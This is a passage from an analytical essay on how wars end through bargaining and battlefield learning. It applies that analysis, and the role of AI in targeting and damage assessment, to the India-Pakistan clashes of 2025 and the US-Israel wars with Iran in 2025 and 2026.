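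A government can answer one of these questions correctly and get the others wrong. An air force may count its enemy's wrecked aircraft accurately but overestimate its chance of winning because it does not know about the enemy's reserves. A country can also win its battles without getting what it wanted. Weisiger points out that the United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government on either country.

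Whether two sides can settle depends most directly on what each expects from more fighting, because each compares that with the proposed deal. Past damage therefore matters only if it changes those expectations.

### How battles can bring forecasts together

In the earlier example, A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.7, and fighting would cost each of them 0.15 of the stake. They can agree only if their estimates add up to at most 1.30, which is 1 plus the combined cost of war. At the start they add up to 1.40.

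Suppose A and B both know that one of them is stronger but disagree about which. The stronger side has a 90 percent chance of winning the war and wins any single battle two times in three. Each side is 75 percent sure that it is stronger, so it puts its chance of winning the war at 70 percent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If A wins a battle, both should double the odds that A is stronger, because A is twice as likely to win a battle if it is the stronger side. A's odds that it is stronger rise from 3:1 to 6:1, and B's odds that A is stronger rise from 1:3 to 2:3.

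| Battles A has won in a row | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | none |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.37 | none |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.72 to 0.83 |

Each victory makes A more confident, but B loses confidence faster, so a deal is possible after A wins the first two battles. If each side wins one battle, their confidence returns to its starting level. Luck can also mislead both sides. The weaker side has a one in nine chance of winning the first two battles, and would then get about 70 percent of the stake.

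Now suppose A has won two battles and, before the two sides settle, B secretly installs new targeting software. B again puts its chance of being the stronger side at 0.75. A, unaware of the software, still puts its own chance at 0.84. The two estimates add up to 1.59, so the sides are further apart than when the war began. B would have to win the next five battles in a row before they could agree, because A would at first put its defeats down to bad luck. If A suspected the change, discarded the old results and returned to its original estimate of 0.7, two victories for B would be enough.

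Changes that only one side knows about make a settlement harder to reach. If both armies had new software and neither could tell which had gained more, each might put its chance of winning near one half, and they could settle at once.

### What offers reveal

A country at war can learn about its enemy from negotiations as well as battles. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which two sides take turns making offers and fight a battle after each rejection. One side does not know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. It learns from the opponent's offers and from the results of battles, which the opponent cannot fake but luck can distort. A weak opponent can pretend to be strong by refusing a deal, but it then has to keep fighting, which it does badly.

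In Slantchev's proposed solution, a weak opponent accepts the first offer. A moderately strong one fights a battle and then makes a reasonable counter-offer. A very strong one makes a demand it knows the other side will reject, then fights again to prove its strength. The war ends when the two sides would learn too little from further fighting to justify it. They need to agree only on how likely the different outcomes are, not on who would eventually win. Slantchev concludes that a willingness to keep fighting can reveal more than the battles themselves. The terms still depend on the military position on the day of the deal, which helps explain attacks just before a truce, such as the Communist offensive in Korea in July 1953.

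Slantchev (2006) later corrected an error in the proof. If a moderately strong side is patient enough, it does better by imitating a very strong one, so its own offers may reveal nothing about its strength. The other side can still learn how strong it is by making an offer that only a moderately strong opponent would accept.

Another model casts more doubt on the link between learning and settlement. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, let the two sides choose when to make offers, instead of making them take turns. Each side then sticks to extreme demands until they have fought much of the war, hoping the other will give in, even though both are becoming less uncertain. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, shows that a few noisy signals about relative strength can raise the risk of war, although enough of them will lower it. A lucky victory, for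 example, might lead a government to demand more than a strong enemy will concede.

### Whether battles hasten settlement

If fighting ends wars by revealing strength, a war should become more likely to end as battles accumulate. If fighting mainly reveals resolve, the chance of peace should rise at first and then fall, because governments that were bluffing drop out early and only determined enemies fight on. *Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) compared these predictions using a US Army database of twentieth-century battles.

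The results fit the idea that fighting reveals resolve. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than at its first battle. The chance rose sharply again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. A surprisingly lopsided victory seemed to help a little, raising the chance of peace from about 8 percent to 25 percent in the most extreme cases, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

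The data cover mainly wars involving Western powers and Israel, and they leave out naval battles such as Tsushima. The pattern held when Ramsay excluded the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars, but it became less certain when the comparison was limited to battles within the same war.

Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, covered more wars by estimating when soldiers died in every war between states in a standard dataset. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely. These findings are more favourable than Ramsay's to the idea that armies learn from battle, but neither study gives much reason to think that one spectacular blow, such as a first strike, will make an enemy settle.

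A government may also need a new leader before it acts on bad news. Weisiger found that leaders with no political ties to the person who started the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it, especially in autocracies. In the Crimean War, Tsar Nicholas I refused to negotiate despite a series of defeats in 1854. *Words of War* records that the two sides met in Vienna only after he died and Alexander II succeeded him, and the talks still failed.

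Some governments fight even though they know they are weaker. Ramos-Mercado estimates in *Reasons for Peace* that in a quarter of wars one side had about ten times the other's military capacity. Argentina is very unlikely to have thought it was stronger than Britain in 1982. A weak government may fight because it hopes its enemy will tire of the war first. If so, battles that confirm its weakness will not change its mind.

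The assumption that both sides learn from fighting which of them is stronger holds best for wars that began because a government was too optimistic. Weisiger's *Logics of War* finds that events usually correct this mistake quickly and with fairly few deaths, and that the most destructive wars have other causes.

### What AI does to each judgement

AI can speed up damage assessment by comparing images of thousands of sites from before and after an attack. An army could then aim its next missiles at the targets it missed instead of at wrecks. It is much harder to judge from above whether a damaged site still works, or what has happened underground, as the dispute over Iran's nuclear sites shows. Some losses are also easy to reverse. An attack on a data centre may destroy the chips, but the targeting software survives if the defender has copies elsewhere.

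Even a correct count of wrecks can mislead. In the earlier example of 100 missile launchers hidden among 100 decoys, an attacker that counts 80 wrecks may think only 20 launchers are left, when there are about 60, and so overestimate its chance of winning. A human analyst might make the same mistake, but several analysts may disagree, which would show that the estimate is doubtful, whereas one program can repeat the error at every site.

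Fabricated images make it harder for the two sides to learn from battles. In the earlier example, two victories in a row were enough to make a deal possible. If reports were wrong about who won one battle in four, and both sides knew this, it would take four reported victories. Governments are harder to mislead than the public because they know their own losses. But they cannot be sure of the enemy's, and they may find it hard to make concessions if voters have seen fabricated images of a victory.

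Very short wars also leave less to learn from. In Ramsay's data, the chance of peace kept rising for more than a month of battle, but a war of drones and missiles may last only a few days. Its result may depend on software that neither side had used before and that both will have replaced by the next war.

If two enemies gave their data to the same AI model and accepted its forecast, the forecast would be no more reliable than their own claims. Each would have to reveal the capabilities it was hiding and would have a reason to exaggerate the rest.

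AI helps least with the political outcome of a war. An army that takes territory faster still has to govern people who may not want it there. Weisiger doubts that even a highly capable AI could find words that persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspect that a message is AI propaganda may resist the occupier more strongly.

### Indicators and public verdicts

Armies cannot weigh everything that happens in a war, so they rely on a few numbers. In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner argues that organizations watch one or two dominant indicators and respond most strongly when these change faster than before. On this view, an army that has lost 1,000 soldiers every month for a year may carry on as usual, while one whose monthly losses have jumped from 200 to 500 to 1,000 is likely to reconsider its strategy. Ramsay found some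 support for this. The timing of a war's end was significantly related to how fast the imbalance in casualties was accelerating, but the imbalance itself had no clear effect.

The choice of indicator can determine which side seems to be winning. In Vietnam, the US Army counted enemy dead, and the count kept rising while North Vietnam replaced its losses and fought on. In Ukraine in November 2026, Russia was slightly ahead by territory gained but doing very badly by Ukraine's count of Russian casualties. AI could make this problem worse because it makes wrecks, strikes and square kilometres easier to count, while an enemy's willingness to keep fighting remains hard to measure.

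Public opinion also distorts judgments of who won. In *Failing to Win* (2006), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that people judge a war partly by what each side wanted and gained, but also by their own earlier expectations, a few vivid events and what politicians and the media tell them. Two of their cases began with surprise attacks. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, Communist forces in South Vietnam suffered heavy losses and failed to hold the cities they attacked. Many Americans still saw it as a defeat for the United States, because their government had told them that the enemy was close to beaten. In 1973, Israel recovered from the Egyptian and Syrian attack and ended the war with troops west of the Suez Canal. Many Israelis still considered the war a failure, while Egyptians celebrated having crossed the canal at all.

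The public can judge a surprise attacker the winner even if it did badly in the fighting. This may make peace easier. Egypt's pride in crossing the Suez Canal in 1973 is often thought to have helped President Sadat negotiate with Israel a few years later. But a government that can expect praise for an attack that fails militarily has less reason to avoid one.

### Opening success and the missing comparison

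An opening strike usually goes better than the attacks that follow because the attacker has had months to plan it and chooses the most exposed targets, and the enemy is not yet on alert. If a surprise attack destroys 40 of an enemy's 100 aircraft on the first day, a planner who expects the same losses every day will predict that none will be left by the end of the third. But by then the survivors may be dispersed or in shelters. The first day's losses are good evidence of what a surprise attack can do, but weak evidence of how attacks will go once the enemy is on alert.

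The damage from a strike also does not show whether the strike was worth making, which depends on what would have happened without it. In the earlier example, where the side that attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning, attacking is worth 0.55 to A. If A had waited, it might have reached a settlement worth 0.6, or B might have attacked, leaving A with 0.15 on average. A was right to strike only if the chance of an attack by B was above one in nine. Photographs of a ruined airfield cannot establish that chance, because it depends on what B would have done if A had waited.

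Governments seldom make this comparison in public. A leader who has ordered a strike can point to the wreckage and say the enemy was about to attack. If no attack comes, the leader can credit the strike.

### The rival claims of India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, and both declared victory.

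The Indian and Pakistani governments disagreed about almost every result. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early review of the evidence, records that India claimed its strikes on 7 May had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians. According to the review, there were probably not many militants at the sites, because Pakistan had ample warning and had reportedly worked to reduce the number of people there.

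The loudest argument was over aircraft losses. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft on the first night. The Wire's *Pakistan Had Tactical Victory on First Night of Op Sindoor* lists them as three French-made Rafales, two other fighters and a large drone. India at first refused to say whether it had lost any. Its Chief of Defence Staff later admitted losses but gave no number, according to South Asia Times' *The Stimson Center Report and the Shattered Indian Narrative*, an article that strongly favours Pakistan's account. Sen (2025) reported in *India Says It Destroyed US, China-Made Jets in Pakistan Conflict* that India's air chief claimed, without providing evidence, that India had destroyed about a dozen Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan said it had lost none (Asialink's *The harsh diplomatic and military lessons of the India-Pakistan conflict*).

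Wreckage settled part of the dispute over India's aircraft losses. Images from Indian Punjab showed a tail fin marked "RAFALE" with the serial number BS 001, which European Security & Defence's *First Rafale lost in combat* (2025) matched to one of the 36 Rafales India had bought. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified the aircraft at two of them as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies. The Stimson Center found evidence that India lost up to four aircraft, though it could not rule out that Indian forces had shot some of them down by mistake.

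Foreign interests made the truth harder to find. A US commission said that China had spread false reports of heavy Indian losses to hurt sales of the Rafale and promote its own J-35 fighter. India could still have lost some jets, although The Week's *How many Indian jets were lost during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) presents the commission's finding as weakening Pakistan's claim to have shot down Rafales. A tail fin with a serial number is better evidence of whether a jet was lost than a general finding about propaganda.

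Aircraft losses are also a poor guide to who was winning. The Wire describes a Swiss study that credited Pakistan with a decisive tactical victory on the opening night but found that India later gained clear air superiority. Stimson Center's review broadly agrees. India struck precisely across much of Pakistan, including air bases on 10 May, while Pakistan did almost no observable damage to Indian military sites after the first night. India's early losses may have been partly due to its decision to leave Pakistan's air defences alone at first to avoid escalation. RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes* also warns against drawing conclusions from the fighter losses without looking at the wider operation.

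It is still unclear whether either side achieved its political aims. India wanted to deter future attacks like the one at Pahalgam, and Pakistan wanted to deter Indian strikes. Neither can prove success by counting the targets it hit, because each would need to know how many attacks would have happened without the fighting.

Ambiguity about the results of the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan probably made it easier to stop. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from the two countries, lists three things that helped to end the fighting: outside mediation, confidence-building measures such as the military hotline, and face-saving narratives. If neither side could prove that the other had lost, neither government had to accept a humiliating defeat in public.

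But ambiguity also did harm during the fighting. Pakistan publicly denied the drone attacks that India reported on the first two nights, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation as unprovoked aggression. Fabricated videos showed Indian officials apologizing and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. Both governments could already claim some success on 7 May, when India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down aircraft, but Pakistan's leaders apparently thought this was not enough to restore deterrence. A face-saving story seems to help only once both sides already want to stop.

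Fear of nuclear war is a more likely reason India and Pakistan stopped fighting. India's strike on the Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, alarmed officials in Washington, who had already begun pressing for a ceasefire. In the example where each side expects to win with probability 0.7, a nuclear danger that raises each side's cost of war from 0.15 to 0.25 makes both willing to accept a share of 0.45, so they can agree to an equal split and stop fighting without settling who was stronger.

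They may then carry the disagreement into the next crisis. McClafferty found that Indians mostly believe India won by showing more willingness to escalate, while Pakistanis worry that India now wants to dominate every level of a conflict. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to begin where this one ended on 10 May. If Indian leaders believe their strikes on air bases won the last conflict, and Pakistani leaders believe they won it in the first night's air battle, each side may open the next one with the move it thinks worked.

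## The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 as a test

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, and the two wars combine most of the problems discussed so far. Both began while diplomacy was under way or had just failed, the second involved heavy use of AI, and each led to a ceasefire that broke down.

### From the talks of 2025 to the blockade of 2026

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. In 2025, back in office, he opened the first direct nuclear talks with Iran since the agreement collapsed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). Israel opposed the talks. On 12 June the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The next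 day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile factories, commanders and scientists. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 21 June. Two days later Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and Trump announced a ceasefire the same day.

That ceasefire lasted eight months. In early 2026 the United States gathered its largest force in the Middle East since the 2003 invasion of Iraq while still negotiating with Iran. Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or, when more highly enriched, be used in bombs. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The United States called its part of the attack Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and effectively closed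 the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas.

Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire, which Trump announced on 7 April. Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the United States began to blockade Iran's ports the next day, though Trump later extended the truce indefinitely. In mid-June the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war. An American official said on 15 June that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, had signed it (Turan, 2026, *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*). Other reports date the signing to 17 June.

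The memorandum held for three weeks. American forces struck more than 80 targets on 7 July after attacks on three commercial ships, and the next day Trump declared the agreement over. The blockade resumed in mid-July. By late August there were no talks on ending the conflict, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). The two sides kept exchanging limited strikes in October and November, and the American government tried not to publicize them, according to NBC sources cited by the Russian magazine Expert (2026).

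On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*). Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The same day, Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

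### What is known about the use of AI

The most widely repeated figure about the 2026 attack, 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, is uncertain. Vision of Humanity attributes all of them to American forces, but a Guardian article of 3 March, *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, gives almost 900 as the total for the United States and Israel together. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) calls the number an estimate.

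Official American figures count targets, which are different from strikes. As Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains, one target may need several strikes, and one strike may use several bombs. The United States said it had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 1,250 in the first 48, a figure reported in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The pace therefore seems to have dropped by about three-quarters on the second day, although both totals are rounded minimums. By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), or about 340 a day. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which ran the operation.)

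On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI can do hours or days of work in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any specific systems.

Cooper's "seconds" can describe only part of planning an attack. Defense One (2026) lists six stages, including building a database of possible targets, matching targets with weapons, taking legal advice and writing orders for units. AI shortens some of them. If planning a raid takes 30 hours, and software cuts a 10-hour search for targets to a few seconds, planning still takes about 20 hours.

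Even so, AI can save a great deal of labour. In an exercise some years before the war, a team of 20 using Maven, the American targeting system, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, confirmed that the operation had used Maven for its strikes on 13,000 targets. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that classified use of the system rose by 89 percent in a month. Peak daily use grew about 45-fold, to some 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. These numbers suggest that military staff relied heavily on the system but do not show how much it improved their decisions.

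The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested targets and gave their precise coordinates (Hvylya). Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how often it was wrong, or how long the same work would have taken without it. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. It is not publicly known whether AI played any part, but faster planning leaves less time to notice that a database is old.

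### AI, air power and preparation

Israel's own figures for its strikes on Iran are weak evidence of the effect of AI. Its air force struck 900 targets in the 12 days of the 2025 war, or 75 a day, and said it hit 500 on the first day of the 2026 war. But Israel was already using an AI system called Habsora to find targets in Gaza in 2023, before either war. The comparison also sets a 12-day average against an opening day, when an attacker can strike targets from a list it prepared beforehand. In Lebanon in September 2024, for example, Israel hit 1,600 targets on the first day of its escalation and only 280 on a day later that week.

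The attackers had other advantages in 2026 that had little to do with AI. Israel had bombed Iran's air defences and missile factories in October 2024. The American force included 200 fighter aircraft, two aircraft carriers and more than 50,000 troops, according to Israel National News. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said the attack took months and in some cases years of planning (IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). The strike on Khamenei drew on nearly two decades of intelligence work. The Spectator Australia reports that Israel used AI to analyse years of this intelligence and anticipate his movements, so the AI still depended on the earlier work.

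AI may have mattered more after the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, which American officials see as a way to keep an enemy from recovering. The Americans hit roughly 500 targets a day between about 4 and 11 March, twice as many as on the second day of the war. This partly supports the premise that a defender may lose too much too early to recover. Better targeting is only one possible cause of the increase, because aircraft can also fly more missions once the enemy's air defences are gone.

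Experts disagree about how much AI contributed. Craig Jones, who studies the role of lawyers in war, told Fortune (2026) that it had vastly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. Prerana Joshi of the Royal United Services Institute described it more modestly as a technology that brings data together faster for decision-makers (RUSI's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026)). AI probably raised the pace of the campaign, but only because the attackers already had the aircraft and the control of the air to act on what it found, so Iran could not have done the same with the same software.

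### Whether striking first changed the odds

Israel called its 2025 attack pre-emptive because Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). The attackers also called their 2026 strikes pre-emptive, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026), and CENTCOM spoke of locations that posed an imminent threat. But fear of a bomb that Iran might build later is a motive for preventive rather than pre-emptive war. Most of Trump's stated aims in 2026 were also preventive. They were to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and navy, keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for armed groups abroad.

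A preventive attacker can still gain from surprise. Caine said on 10 March 2026 that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent since the start of the war and its drone attacks by 83 percent. Iran had launched more than 500 missiles and 2,000 drones in the first days, yet only seven American troops had died by 11 March. If Iran had fired first, with its commanders alive and every launcher intact, it might have killed many more.

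This is good evidence that attacking first reduced the attackers' losses, but weaker evidence that it raised their chance of success. Suppose the United States and Israel had a 0.90 chance of crippling Iran's missile force if they struck first and a 0.85 chance if Iran did. The first-strike advantage would be 0.05, far too small to rule out a deal when each side's cost of war is 0.15, as in the earlier examples. Nobody knows the real figures, but American and Israeli aircraft would have been much stronger than Iran's air defences whichever side struck first.

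The fall in Iranian launches is also ambiguous, because Iran could have been losing launchers or saving its remaining missiles. Iran was still able to fire at a base in Jordan in September 2026, when Jordan said it had intercepted 18 ballistic missiles.

The attack did even less to stop Iran from closing the strait. Small boats, mines and coastal missiles are cheap and easy to scatter. Enough of them survived to keep hurting the attackers and the rest of the world, so they have worked somewhat like a second-strike capability. In late August the United States was still bombing positions that it said Iran was using to lay mines. The British navy's monitoring centre counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and in early December oil cost over 30 percent more than before the war.

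Nine months after the attack, Trump had not clearly achieved any of his main aims, and the Islamic Republic was still in power. A larger force or a longer bombing campaign might have achieved more, but a more successful first night probably would not have, because the attack had already killed the supreme leader that night.

The wars could still make striking first more attractive to Iran. It has twice lost senior commanders in the opening hours of a war, so its leaders have a reason to fire sooner next time or let junior officers fire without orders. Either change would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if firing first barely improved Iran's chance of winning.

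### What attacks during diplomacy did to later talks

Both attacks gave Iran reason to fear that negotiations were a cover. The American case in 2026 is less clear, because the United States attacked after Iran had refused its main demand, and the talks may have been a real attempt to avoid a war that American forces were openly preparing. Israel was not a party to the talks it interrupted in 2025, but Trump backed its aims and joined the war eight days after it began, so Iran had little reason to distinguish between the two governments.

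Iranian officials have cited this history ever since. After the memorandum was signed, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran was designing both the negotiations and the implementation around mistrust and past broken promises, according to the Greek site Dnews (2026). *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026) reports that militant groups chanted death threats against Araghchi and Ghalibaf for negotiating the memorandum. No complete list of Iran's seven conditions is public, but they appear to include a guarantee against further attacks, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

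The wars did the clearest damage to inspections. In November, Iran told the IAEA's members that it had no solid guarantee that the United States would not use information from inspections for new attacks. Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that inspectors had not had access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Inspections normally make promises easier to trust, but when an attack is likely, the information they produce can also be used to choose targets. A larger first-strike advantage makes this problem worse, because knowing where targets are is more useful to a side that can destroy them at once.

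Yet Iran kept negotiating. It resumed nuclear talks within eight months of the first attack and had delegates in Islamabad six weeks after the second. In the earlier example, fear of a trick ruled out talks because a government had to lower its guard to take part. Iran went to Islamabad with its forces ready and the strait still largely closed to traffic, so talking exposed it to little extra danger.

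Much of the mistrust also predates these attacks. Trump abandoned the 2015 agreement before any surprise attack, and Iranian hardliners had threatened the men who negotiated it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026) links the later weakness of officials who favoured concessions to the failure of the memorandum. By December, Trump saw no need for a deal because he thought the blockade was working. The attacks have made an agreement harder to verify, but they do not explain most of the deadlock.

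### Why the first ceasefire failed

The ceasefire of June 2025 stopped the fighting but did not settle the disputes over enrichment, missiles and sanctions. Iran did not account for its highly enriched uranium, so its enemies could not tell whether it was close to a bomb. They had also just shown that they could attack its nuclear sites. After the truce, they still had both a motive for a preventive war and the means to fight one.

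In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, a truce is weak when an attacker expects to be able to settle soon after a failed attack. This may explain why a second attack on Iran looked tempting. The 2025 war had lasted only 12 days, and American officials predicted that the 2026 operation would take several weeks, though they allowed that it might take longer. If in December they had expected a blockade and attacks on shipping, the attack would have been less attractive. On this reading, the ceasefire failed because a sudden attack seemed powerful and unlikely to lead to a long or damaging war.

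But Iran had warning of the attack that ended the truce. It could see the American build-up, and Trump had threatened to intervene over the killing of protesters in January. The attack came when Iran refused to give up enrichment altogether, not because Iran had let down its guard. This looks more like failed coercion, in which the stronger side demanded more than the weaker side would concede, than like an attack driven by fear that the other side would strike first.

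### The different terms of the second ceasefire

The truce of April 2026 began as a simple pause, but the June memorandum added much stricter terms. Its first clause committed both countries and their allies not to start another war, according to Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026). i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time* summarizes the rest:

| Subject | What the memorandum required |
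|---|---|
| Final deal | Negotiations lasting up to 60 days, unless both sides agreed to extend them |
| American blockade | Removal to begin at once and finish within 30 days |
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran to make its "best efforts" to allow free passage for 60 days, and to clear mines within 30 |
| Enriched uranium | Dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the basic method, with details still to be agreed |
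| Sanctions | Immediate permission for Iran to export oil, and an end to all sanctions on a schedule set by the final deal |
| American forces | No reinforcements during the talks, and withdrawal from near Iran within 30 days of a final deal |
| Monitoring | A joint mechanism to oversee the agreement |

Unlike the 2025 truce, the memorandum gave each side something it could withhold. The United States could keep its blockade if Iran kept the strait closed, and vice versa. This should have helped make the agreement self-enforcing.

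The order of the steps was less favourable to Iran. Iran had to clear its mines within a month, while the American forces that had attacked it would stay nearby until after a final deal. An American official confirmed that those forces would remain at their current strength during the talks. If striking first gives a large advantage, Iran had good reason to fear giving up the mines, its best protection, while those forces were still in range.

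Some concessions were also easier to reverse than others. The permission to export oil was due to last until 21 August, but the American government withdrew it on 7 July. Iran would have needed much longer to enrich diluted uranium again, so it had a reason to delay the dilution while it doubted American promises. American officials, who tied the release of Iranian money to "performance", had a reason to release none of it until Iran acted.

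The memorandum broke down over shipping. Iran told ships to use a route along its own coast and declared part of Omani waters a restricted zone. The three ships attacked in July were reportedly near Oman's coastline. The United States held that the strait was open to everyone, and responded to the attacks by striking air defences, radar sites and more than 60 small boats (Mint's *Trump calls Iran govt ‘cancer’*). Iran's deputy foreign minister said the American strikes had broken the first two points of the memorandum, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega (2026). Because the memorandum promised only best efforts and free passage, each government could accuse the other of breaking it first.

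On 9 July the United States hit about 90 more targets, and Iran attacked sites in Kuwait and Qatar. The Indian Express' *Ceasefire collapse* (2026) notes that talks on a permanent deal had been due to resume after Khamenei's funeral. Neither side had gained much by moving first. They were retaliating over control of the strait. An agreed shipping route with a neutral body to judge incidents might have prevented this breakdown, but it would not have settled who controls the strait, which was still one of the main disputes in December.

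### What the strikes destroyed

The Trump administration said the June 2025 strikes had significantly set back Iran's ability to make weapons-grade uranium, while the IAEA judged that they had delayed the programme by only months. By November 2026 it was clear that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working, but the stock of highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. These findings are compatible because damage to buildings does not alone determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. A country with a hidden stock and some spare centrifuges might need much less time than the damage to its plants suggests.

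No government has been able to settle the matter from outside Iran. A year after the attack, Iran had still not told the IAEA what had happened to the sites or the material, according to *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026). When the agency's head said in late June that his inspectors would visit, an Iranian diplomat replied that they could do so only after a final deal (Associated Press, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*, 2026). In November the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on the programme, so faster analysis of damage reports had evidently left gaps in what it knew.

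Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the request for inspections was probably meant to assess "the effectiveness of American weaponry" (Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*). The objection is self-serving but reasonable. Inspectors might reveal where to aim next if the uranium survived, and Iran would lose a bargaining chip if they found that it had not. The threat of more bombing gives Iran a reason for secrecy in either case, so its secrecy is poor evidence of whether the uranium survived. Normally an enemy might take secrecy as a sign that it had, since a government with nothing left could avoid another attack by proving it.

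Reports disagree about whether the attackers hit nuclear sites again in 2026. The Arab News report says they did, while Cyprus Mail says there have been no major strikes on such sites since 2025. A satellite image of Natanz from 7 March 2026 showed no new damage. Cyprus Mail may not have counted the 2026 strikes as major, or those strikes may have hit somewhere other than Natanz.

### Who claimed to have won

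Events soon cast doubt on some of the American government's claims. On 11 March 2026, when American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces hit roughly 7,500 more by 6 April. On 1 May the White House said that hostilities had "terminated", but American and Iranian forces exchanged fire six days later, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* (2026) records.

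Iranian claims have been at least as doubtful. The Revolutionary Guard said in July that it had destroyed 85 major American military installations in Bahrain and Kuwait. It also reports ships hitting mines almost every day and rarely offers evidence.

By December, accounts of the war relied on different measures. CENTCOM said its blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and in November it had estimated the value of the oil Iran could not export at more than $30 billion. The shipping analysis firm Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, though the White House said shipping lanes were open and safe. Trump said the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran", while Rezaei accused him of lacking the courage to admit defeat.

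The opening strikes removed most doubt about who was stronger in the air. The destruction of much of Iran's navy and the steep fall in its missile fire support the view that a large first-mover advantage let the attackers win the military contest in the first days, and that Iran has merely refused to admit it. But both governments seem to expect time to favour them, Trump because of the blockade and Iran because of the price of oil, and nine months of fighting have not brought their forecasts close enough for a settlement. The two sides are now testing which of them can bear economic losses for longer, something that can't be measured by counting destroyed targets.

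### The limits of an unequal pair

These wars are a poor guide to a war between equals. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no way to bomb the United States, and its allies in Lebanon and Syria had suffered heavy losses before either war began. The attackers could therefore strike without risking their own survival. A war between China and the United States would cause far greater losses, and its first night would be less one-sided, so the same software could affect the decision to attack quite differently.

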